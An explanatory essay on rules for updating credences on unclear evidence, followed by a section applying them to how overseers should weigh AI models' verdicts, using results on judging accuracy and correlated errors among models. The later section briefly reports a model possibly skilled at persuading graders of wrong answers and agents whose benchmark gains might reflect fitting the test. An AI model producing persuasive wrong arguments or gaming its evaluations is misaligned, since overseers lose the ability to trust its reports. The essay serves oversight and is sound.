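Konek's rule, J-Kon, is for people who cannot describe the experience that changed their credences. After the experience, the person estimates how likely they were to have it in each possibility. Konek calls these conditional chance estimates. The person then multiplies each old credence by the matching estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. The arithmetic is the same as for conditioning on R, but the person needs no opinion about the experience until they have had it, and can refer to it as "that experience".

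Konek applies the rule to someone who leans on an elbow, feels their arm tingle and suddenly becomes 99% confident that they are having a heart attack. Before the tingling, their credence was 0.001 that they were having a heart attack and 0.5 that they had been leaning on the elbow for an hour.

| Possibility | Before | Estimated chance of the experience | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning, heart attack | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
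| Leaning, no heart attack | 0.4995 | 0.10 | 0.893 |
| Not leaning, heart attack | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| Not leaning, no heart attack | 0.4995 | 0.01 | 0.089 |

Jeffrey's rule would have accepted as an input the 0.99 credence in a heart attack formed in panic. J-Kon corrects it to about 0.018, because heart attacks are so rare that most such experiences have another cause. The credence in leaning rises to 0.90.

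When a stranger now confirms that the person was leaning, the credence in a heart attack falls to 0.0098. So leaning has become a defeater, though it was irrelevant before. If the stranger had said the person was not leaning, the credence would have risen to about 0.09.

The discount is only partial. The final figure is about half of 0.018 but nearly ten times the original 0.001, because on these estimates a heart attack makes the experience 9.9 times as likely even for someone who has been leaning. The figure would return to 0.001 only if the person thought that, given the leaning, the experience was equally likely with or without a heart attack. The buyer had to meet the same condition for D.

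J-Kon also solves the buyer's problem with the surveyor's manner. When the manner raised the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.95 by a two-cell update, learning D lowered it only to 0.68. Suppose the buyer instead estimates how likely that manner was in each of the four cases: 0.3 for a reliable surveyor with a sound house, 0.1 for a reliable surveyor with an unsound one, and 0.2 for an unreliable surveyor with either.

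| Possibility | After the words | Estimate | Product | After the manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sound, D true | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| House not sound, D true | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| House sound, D false | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.911 |
| House not sound, D false | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

The probability of H again reaches 0.95, but learning D now returns it to 0.5. The calculation also lowers the probability of D to about 0.07, a change the buyer had to judge separately in the four-cell update. Only the ratios between the estimates matter, so the buyer doesn't need to know how common such a manner is.

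### When Konek's rule and Jeffrey's agree

In another of Konek's cases, Nahdika, a pathologist, has credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in two cancers and a benign tumour. Looking down the microscope changes these to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If she estimates the chance of that experience at 0.3 for either cancer and 0.9 for the benign tumour, J-Kon gives her the same figures and matches Jeffrey's rule on everything else. If she instead thinks the first cancer was twice as likely as the second to produce the experience, and so raises her estimate for the first to 0.6, J-Kon gives 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8.

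Konek shows that the two rules agree only if the estimates are the same throughout each cell of Jeffrey's partition and their ratios between cells match the changes the experience produced in the odds. The first condition fails whenever the experience creates a new undercutting defeater for a cell. Leaning makes the tingling more likely for someone who is not having a heart attack, so "no heart attack" is too coarse to be a single cell.

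J-Kon can also allow for mistakes in reading a report, which sometimes matter more than they did for the buyer. Vanji has a credence of 0.001 that she has HIV, and takes a test that gives the right answer 95% of the time. If she reads the result as positive and is certain of her reading, her credence in HIV rises to 0.019. Suppose instead she thinks her nerves would make her misread 1% of negative results as positive. Positive results are rare, so her credence that the test was positive is only 0.84, and her credence in HIV rises to 0.016 instead of 0.019.

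Repeated glimpses also cause no trouble as long as the estimates take account of earlier experiences, because the estimates for a second glimpse are then nearly the same under every possibility.

### Conditioning in a larger space

J-Kon is equivalent to a restricted form of what Jeffrey called superconditioning. A change from p to q is a case of superconditioning if someone could

- add further propositions to those the person has opinions about,
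- extend p to cover them,
- condition on one of the added propositions, and
- recover q by ignoring the additions.

Diaconis and Zabell proved that superconditioning can change credences p into q exactly when the ratios q(X)/p(X) have an upper limit. With finitely many possibilities, that excludes only changes that raise a credence from zero. Superconditioning by itself therefore permits almost any change, as Jeffrey's rule does on the finest partition.

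Konek adds three requirements. The imagined person must condition on a proposition that describes the experience itself. The extended credences must obey the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. A single extension of the person's earliest credences must account for all their later ones. Konek calls superconditioning that meets these requirements "gilded" and proves that a person's successive credences have this form exactly when they fit J-Kon. The person only has to change their mind as if they had done the calculation.

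The argument for following the rule is based on accuracy, meaning how close credences are to the truth. Konek scores a person's whole sequence of credences, counting each stage only in the possibilities where the experiences that led to it occur. For any sequence that does not fit J-Kon, some sequence that does fit it has higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. No sequence that fits J-Kon can be improved on in this way.

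Konek compares this to choosing between two urns that contain red and blue balls in the same unknown proportion. Someone adds a red ball to the second urn, and you will win £100 if a red ball comes out of the urn you choose. You should choose the second urn whatever the original proportion was. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that there are finitely many possibilities and that the person gives none of them zero credence.

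The argument supports consistent estimates, but it does not show that any particular estimates are good. The two-cell update that caused the buyer's trouble fits J-Kon if the buyer estimates that, whether or not D is true, the letter was nine times as likely for a sound house as for an unsound one. The Principal Principle can exclude that estimate. If D is the claim that the surveyor has one fixed chance of writing "sound", whatever the house is like, and the buyer has no belief connecting that chance with the house's condition, the buyer must estimate that, given D, the letter was equally likely for a sound house and an unsound one. If the surveyor is merely careless, the buyer has to find the ratio some other way.

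Konek accepts this and agrees with Jeffrey that good inputs depend on skill in a particular field. But a pathologist can learn how often an experience accompanies each kind of tumour, which is a clearer task than learning which new credences to adopt.

### Yablo's active conditioning

Strict conditioning on a proposition E never changes credences conditional on E. Yablo argues that these credences should sometimes change, because the way a person learns E can suggest how E came to be true.

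Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one of Al's and Betty's landed heads. Conditioning on this gives a credence of 1/3 that both landed heads and 1/6 that all three did. But suppose you learned it by seeing one of their two coins land heads, without being able to tell whose it was, while a curtain hid the other. The hidden coin still has an even chance of heads, so your credence should be 1/2 that both landed heads and 1/4 that all three did.

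Yablo's rule averages over what the learning event may have shown you:

q(X) = the sum, over each fact F that the event may have shown, of q(the event showed F) × p(X | the event showed F)

Here F must be everything the event showed, so that the cases do not overlap. You are equally likely to have seen Al's heads or Betty's, and in either case the other coin has a 1/2 chance of heads. Your credence in two heads is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

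The rule has the form of Jeffrey's rule, with the possible showings as cells, but it is not rigid on E. Yablo acknowledges a debt to Konek. Defenders of strict conditioning can reply that you should condition on how you learned E as well as on E, but Yablo doubts that anyone has useful prior opinions about a full description of how they learned something.

Yablo doesn't discuss undercutting, and the rule gives the buyer little help. It starts from certainty in E, and a learning event can show only truths. If the surveyor's verdicts are unconnected with the truth, the letter shows nothing about the house, so the buyer would first have to add that possibility as a cell and choose its probability.

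The rule bears more directly on a narrower kind of undercutting. Suppose you thought there was a slight chance that you had not seen a coin and had only read a sign saying that the coins were not both tails. If you then learn that you only read the sign, your credence in two heads should fall from about 1/2 to 1/3, because you lose the extra support from seeing a coin. You remain certain of E, that at least one coin was heads.

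### When rigidity holds and Jeffrey's rule still misleads

Sure-loss arguments give Jeffrey's rule a strong defence, and its rivals need an equally strong one. According to Trpin, Brad Armendt gave the argument against departing from the rule in 1980, and Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that people who follow it are safe from sure losses. Trpin shows that following the rule can still make someone nearly certain of something false.

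Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of one of two bacterial strains, A and B, and gives each a credence of 0.5. A characteristic is present in 75% of the inspectable parts of strain A and in every part of strain B. The sample is strain B. Freya inspects 40 different parts, and each time ends up 70% confident that she has seen the characteristic. She updates by Jeffrey's rule on whether it is present, and rigidity holds. Her credence in strain A rises to 0.6 after one inspection, 0.89 after ten, and 0.99 after forty.

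Freya goes wrong by treating her first impression as evidence against the characteristic, with a Bayes factor of 1/3. Her credence that the characteristic would be present was 0.875 (odds of 7:1) before the first inspection and 0.7 (odds of 7:3) after it. She then does much the same thing another 39 times.

Trpin proves that this happens whenever the credence after each inspection is no higher than the lowest probability any hypothesis gives the characteristic. The hypothesis with that lowest probability always gains credence, whatever the person believed at first. If Freya had started with a credence of 0.99 in strain B, two inspections would have reduced it to 0.53. In the two-strain case, she ends up favouring strain B only if she is more than 87.5% confident at each inspection.

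One reply is that Freya's experiences were misleading, because they made her less confident of something true. Trpin answers that she was always more confident that the characteristic was present than absent, and that Jeffrey's rule gives too much weight to how sure a person feels. Trpin considers using the rule only when an experience seems significant enough, but admits that users could then excuse any bad result by saying they should not have applied it. Another probabilistic rule, which gives extra credence to the best explanation, does better in some cases but exposes the user to sure losses.

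J-Kon treats the case differently. Suppose impressions like Freya's are 7/3 times as common when the characteristic is present as when it is absent, with chances of, say, 0.7 and 0.3. Such an impression then has a chance of 0.7 if the sample is strain B, and of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 if it is strain A. Each inspection therefore multiplies the odds on strain B by 7/6, and forty independent inspections raise her credence in it to 0.998. If the impressions were in fact more common when the characteristic was absent, J-Kon would correctly raise her credence in strain A instead. To use J-Kon, Freya has to say which is the case, whereas Jeffrey's rule requires only her final confidence.

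The buyer can make Freya's mistake with letters. If their credence in H is already 0.95 and they record another favourable letter as "H is 0.9", they have counted the letter against the house. No bookmaker could exploit this mistake, and checking for rigidity would not reveal it.

### What each rule needs and what it settles

| Rule | What the user supplies | What the rule then settles |
|---|---|---|
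| Strict conditioning on R | A statement of the report, and prior opinions about how each kind of source behaves | All new credences, including how much to discount for D |
| Jeffrey's rule on H and not-H | A new credence in H | All other credences, but with no discount for D |
| Jeffrey's rule on four cells | A new credence for each combination of H and D | Credences in everything else, such as future repairs |
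| Extended holistic rule | A list of theories, and the evidence the user has under each | Credences in the theories and in H, and the discount for listed faults |
| J-Kon | An estimate of how likely the experience was in each possibility | All new credences, including the discount and any change in D |
| Active conditioning | Probabilities for what the learning event showed | Credences in everything else, given that the user is certain of E |

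Strict conditioning is the best choice for a written report, because the buyer can form opinions about surveyors before the letter arrives and then has nothing left to adjust. If the buyer might have misread the letter, the holistic rule or J-Kon will let them give up R later.

For an impression that nobody can describe, J-Kon is better than a four-cell update because the buyer can check an estimate against past cases, and it is harder to count the same experience twice. But a buyer may find it easier to say how confident they would be in the house if they learned D than how likely the surveyor's manner was. They can then fill in the four cells directly and divide the new odds on H by the old odds, once within D and once within not-D, to see how much weight they have given the manner in each case.

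None of the rules determines how much weight the buyer should give a careless surveyor's report. With the earlier Bayes factor of 1.5, learning of the carelessness lowers the probability of H to 0.6, but with a factor of 3 it would lower it only to 0.75. The buyer can find out which factor is closer to the truth by checking careless surveyors' past reports against the condition of the houses.

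## Apply the discount when judging an AI system's outputs

Researchers have started to check AI systems' verdicts against expert opinion, much as the buyer might check surveyors' past reports. Their results matter to overseers, the people who must decide how far to rely on such systems. Suppose an overseer can fund one of two research proposals, A and B, and asks a language model which is better. H now stands for "A is the better proposal", and the overseer starts with p(H) = 0.5. The model picks A and argues for its choice.

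If the overseer records "the model picked A", they can condition on that record and change how much weight they give it when they learn more about the model. If they instead read the model's argument and are convinced of H, they keep only the new belief, and later learning about the model's faults may not change it.

### What a logged verdict is worth

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each question's proposals went to four of the researchers, who scored them first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

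The test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A model is right if it picks the one that researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77% of the time.

If a source has the same probability a of being right whichever proposal is better, its verdict has a Bayes factor of a/(1 − a). This is 1.5 for the model and about 3.3 for a researcher. If the overseer starts at even odds, the model's verdict raises their credence in H to 0.60, and a researcher's would raise it to 0.77.

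Suppose the overseer treated the model as equal to a human expert before the TASTE results came out. If they kept a log of past verdicts, they can redo the old calculations at 60%, or at 50% if they later learn that the model is only guessing.

| Credence in H before asking | Model's pick | Credence in H at 77% accuracy | At 60% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
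| 0.7 | B | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the correction changes the decision. The overseer first favored A, then deferred to the model and funded B. At the measured accuracy, they should have stayed with A. They can see this only if they wrote down their earlier credence and the model's pick, because they can't work out from "0.41" alone how much of that figure came from the model.

### When the overseer has read the argument

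Suppose the model's argument raised the overseer's credence in H from 0.5 to 0.9, and they recorded nothing else. If they made this change by a Jeffrey update on H and not-H, then by the theorem about rigid updates, learning that the model does no better than chance leaves their credence at 0.9.

If the overseer has checked every step of an argument and every fact in it, the author's track record no longer matters, just as a valid proof is no worse for coming from a poor mathematician. But a model's argument for funding a research proposal usually includes claims that the overseer takes on trust, such as how well a technique will carry over to future systems. The model also chose which considerations to mention. For both reasons, the overseer's belief still depends partly on the model, whether or not they think of it that way.

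The overseer can handle this by treating their own reaction as the evidence, as the pathologist did with her trained eye. Suppose the model picks the better proposal 60% of the time, and the overseer finds its arguments convincing 80% of the time whichever proposal it defends. The probability of a convincing argument for A is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if B is better. The Bayes factor is 1.5, so the credence in H should be 0.60, the same as if the overseer had seen only the verdict.

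If the overseer is harder to convince when the model is wrong, the argument adds some evidence. If the model convinces them 80% of the time when its pick is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, the two probabilities are 0.48 and 0.16. The factor is then 3 and the credence is 0.75, so 0.9 is still too high. The overseer cannot work out these rates from how convinced they feel, but they can ask the model to argue for B as well. If that argument would have persuaded them equally well, their reaction to the first one is weak evidence.

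A model trained to please its graders might be especially good at arguing for wrong answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suggests something similar about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he considers very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression and does not measure how often the model persuades people of something false, but it is a reason to give more credence to the possibility that an answer's persuasiveness is no longer a good sign of its truth.

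The discussions in TASTE give some evidence about how argument affects evaluators, although the researchers argued with each other and not with an AI system. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after, so on average the discussions did not bring researchers closer to the views of people outside their pair.

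The result depended on how confident the researchers were. When they reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, the only figure clearly above chance. It fell from 49% to 42% when they reported medium confidence, and from 56% to 46% when they reported weak confidence. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the rise may be partly luck. Still, an overseer would be wrong to treat being persuaded as a sign of being right, especially if the conversation left them only moderately sure.

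### Telling a judge to ignore something

An overseer who learns of a fault might try to correct for it by telling a human or AI judge to disregard the suspect material. In TASTE, the scoring guide, which the models were given, asked judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications suggested 42% of the time that the question had driven their choice, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

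Baig and colleagues then hid the question from the models, and accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, but the result suggests that removing a distraction works better than warning a model about it.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which stops a general preference for the first proposal from favouring either side. Even after this averaging, the models whose probabilities shifted most with the order tended to score worse.

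These judges received their instructions before they formed a view. Someone who already believes H because of a discredited argument has the harder task of working out what they would have thought without it. If the decision matters, they can avoid this problem by asking someone who has not read the argument, or a model in a new session without it, to judge the two proposals.

### How firm the figure of 60% is

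With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5's true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%, so a verdict from it might justify a credence as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.7. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and some appear in as many as ten pairs.

Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models, and the highest of many scores will usually be above chance even if every model is guessing. If all 19 had picked at random and independently, the top score would have reached 60% about half the time.

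Two other results make luck a less likely explanation. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering. It was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and someone guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand attempts. If the 69% and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. An overseer might therefore give Fable 5's verdict a Bayes factor of 2.2 when the proposals answer different questions, and no weight when they answer the same one.

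All the other models scored close enough to chance that they may have been guessing. A score near chance undercuts a model's verdicts just as D undercut the surveyor's, so an overseer who had logged those verdicts should return to the credences they had before asking. If a model scored clearly below chance, and the pattern held, its verdict would be evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, the picks of a model that is right 40% of the time have a Bayes factor of 2/3, so hearing it recommend A should lower a credence of 0.5 in H to 0.4.

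One low score would be weak support for such a reversal. The lowest score in TASTE was about 41%, and if 19 models picked at random, we would expect about one to score that low. Suppose that, before testing a model, the overseer has a credence of 0.05 that it is right 40% of the time, 0.55 that it is right half the time and 0.40 that it is right 60% of the time. The model then gets 37 of the 92 pairs right, or 40%. Conditioning on this score changes the three credences to about 0.35, 0.65 and less than 0.01. The model's expected accuracy is then about 0.47, so its recommendation of A should lower the credence in H only from 0.5 to 0.47.

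The overseer would have more reason to believe in a reversal if a second test reproduced it or someone found its cause. One possible cause is that the system attends to the question instead of the proposals.

A small test can show that a good judge does better than guessing, but showing this for a mediocre judge takes a much larger one. To have an 80% chance of telling a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 190 independent pairs. For a judge who is right 77% of the time, about 25 pairs are enough.

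### What the experts' labels measure

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and their preferences may be wrong. To get the 77% figure, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. They could do this for 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

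If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability e² + (1 − e)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives e = 0.87. A model that agrees with the researchers' labels 60% of the time would then be right about 64% of the time, because some of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. On these assumptions, if you start at even odds, a researcher's verdict justifies a credence of 0.87 in the chosen proposal, and the model's verdict justifies a credence of 0.64.

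The independence assumption is doubtful, however. The ten researchers came from two organisations and may share opinions about which topics matter. Researchers and models may also both overrate well-written proposals, in which case the model's true accuracy could be below 60%.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. An expert's label cannot settle the last two kinds of disagreement, because the answer depends on research that nobody has done or on what a funder values.

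A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *TASTE*, objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal. The published timetable confirms this, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. The commenter also thought the models had too little chance to show what they could do, because they wrote little before answering and could not search the web.

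The 77% figure also depends on the choice of pairs. Baig and colleagues kept pairs that one researcher thought were far apart in quality. Across all pairs that shared a question, before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. An overseer choosing between two proposals of similar quality should give even an expert's verdict less weight than 77% would justify.

### Other kinds of verdict and other tasks

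A single accuracy figure is enough when a model chooses between two proposals, because there is no reason to expect it to be better at recognising one than the other. When the model accepts or rejects each proposal separately, the overseer needs two error rates, one for sound proposals and one for unsound ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gives both for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by comparing its verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, the model recognised 100% of the high-soundness proposals but only 5.4% of the low-soundness ones, so it approved almost everything.

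| Prompt | Approves high-soundness proposals | Approves low-soundness proposals | Bayes factor of an approval | Credence in soundness, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 94.6% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Aggressive | 74.4% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 0.63 |

An approval under the standard prompt is almost no evidence, but a rejection would be strong evidence, because the model rejected none of the high-soundness proposals. The aggressive prompt made approvals more informative and rejections less so. An overseer therefore has to log the prompt with each verdict to know which row applies.

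Accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to accuracy on another, even when they sound alike. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments in AI research. Each model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts on eight tasks. It matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

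Yet its predecessor Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE. Part of the difference may come from improvements between the two versions, but the tasks also differ. In TasteVal the model sees how each experiment turned out and can correct itself, while in TASTE it has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. Success on TasteVal therefore gives an overseer little reason to trust a model's judgment of an untried plan.

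### When AI systems check one another

Experts are expensive, so an overseer may ask a second model whether it agrees with the first. How much agreement is worth depends on how often the two go wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

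p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones, so one acceptance has a Bayes factor of 9. If the errors were independent, both models would accept a false claim 1% of the time and a true one 81% of the time, so joint acceptance would have a Bayes factor of 81. With a correlation of 0.25 on both kinds of claim, these rates rise to 3.25% and 83.25%, and the factor drops to about 26, which means the second model's acceptance multiplies the odds by about 2.8 instead of 9.

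Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about this size. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same fixed claims in five datasets. The average correlation between the models' written answers was 0.25, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. For the worst combinations, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. If half of all the claims are true, joint acceptance by such a pair raises a credence from 0.5 only to 0.63.

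They also tried reading the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called linear probes, which sometimes detect that a claim is false when the model's written answer does not. This reduced joint acceptance of false claims to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate; their errors were just as correlated as those of the written answers.

Choosing models from different developers helped little. With one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly. The benefit was limited because changing the correlation affects only the second term of the formula, and a more distant model may also make more mistakes. Between individual pairs of models, joint acceptance of false claims ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the overseer gains more by finding accurate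 checkers than by finding unrelated ones.

An overseer can detect some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models about each claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared error. But the method finds only contradictions. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, it can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

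Larger panels have the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

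9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Unanimity was more informative than a bare majority, but much less informative than it would have been if the models were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed (odds of about 10,000 to 1). Items on which everyone agrees also tend to be easy, so one judge alone would have achieved some of that 90.9% accuracy.

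Models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the overseer cannot pick out those answers without knowing which model to believe.

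An overseer also can't rely on developers' public statements to learn which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection. Both models got about 22% of the questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The paper also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. These studies mostly used models that have since been surpassed, so the exact correlations may have changed, but the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect that they have fallen.

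The table applies these results to the choice between A and B. The overseer starts from even odds, and the first model, which is 60% accurate, picks A. The third row uses the correlation from Kohli's panel, which judged a different kind of question.

| Second opinion, also in favour of A | Credence in H |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| A second model, 60% accurate, with independent errors | 0.69 |
| A second model, 60% accurate, with a correlation of 0.39 | 0.64 |
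| A researcher, 77% accurate, with independent errors | 0.83 |

If the second model disagrees, the overseer should go back to 0.5, because the two models are equally accurate. The correlation doesn't change this, but it does make disagreement rarer. An overseer who is reassured whenever the second model doesn't disagree will therefore miss the mistakes that both models make.

### A procedure for the overseer

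1. **Write down a credence in H before asking.** The overseer should also note how accurate they take the system to be on this kind of question. Conditioning needs both numbers, so this step follows from the formal results. The accuracy itself has to come from a test such as TASTE.

2. **Log the verdict separately from the conclusion.** The entry should give the model's version, the prompt, the order in which it saw the options and what it picked. The theorem is the reason for separating them. The experiments show why the details matter, because order and prompt both changed what the models answered. If the overseer intends to read the model's argument, they should log the verdict and their new credence first, and then note separately how far the argument moved them.

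3. **Keep one credence for a fault in the system and another for a fault in the single output.** Suppose the overseer gives a credence of 0.2 to the model's guessing on all questions of this kind, and, independently, 0.05 to something having spoiled this one answer, such as a file that cut off half of proposal B. If the model is right 63% of the time when neither fault is present, its overall accuracy is 0.6. On finding the damaged file, the overseer returns this verdict to 0.5 and leaves the others nearly alone. On learning that the model guesses, they return every such verdict to 0.5. The arithmetic is a matter of probability theory, and so is the need for a catch-all to cover faults that nobody has listed. Only experience with the system can supply the 0.2 and the 0.05.

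4. **Recompute past conclusions when evidence about reliability arrives.** The overseer goes back to the stored credences and applies the new accuracy to every verdict it covers, which gives the same answer as if they had known the accuracy from the start. This too is a formal result. How far the news should spread to other models is an empirical matter, and the measured correlations suggest that a serious fault in one model should reduce confidence in others, including models from other developers. Where the overseer has kept only a belief and no log, they should judge the question again without the argument, or ask someone who has not seen it.

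5. **Check against a source that fails for different reasons.** Probability theory shows how much an independent check would add, but only measurement can show which checks are independent. Where success is measurable, the best check may be a test of the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception, and let benchmarks decide which methods worked. The agents had been working to raise their scores on those benchmarks, so a high score there could partly reflect a method that suited the test. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over.
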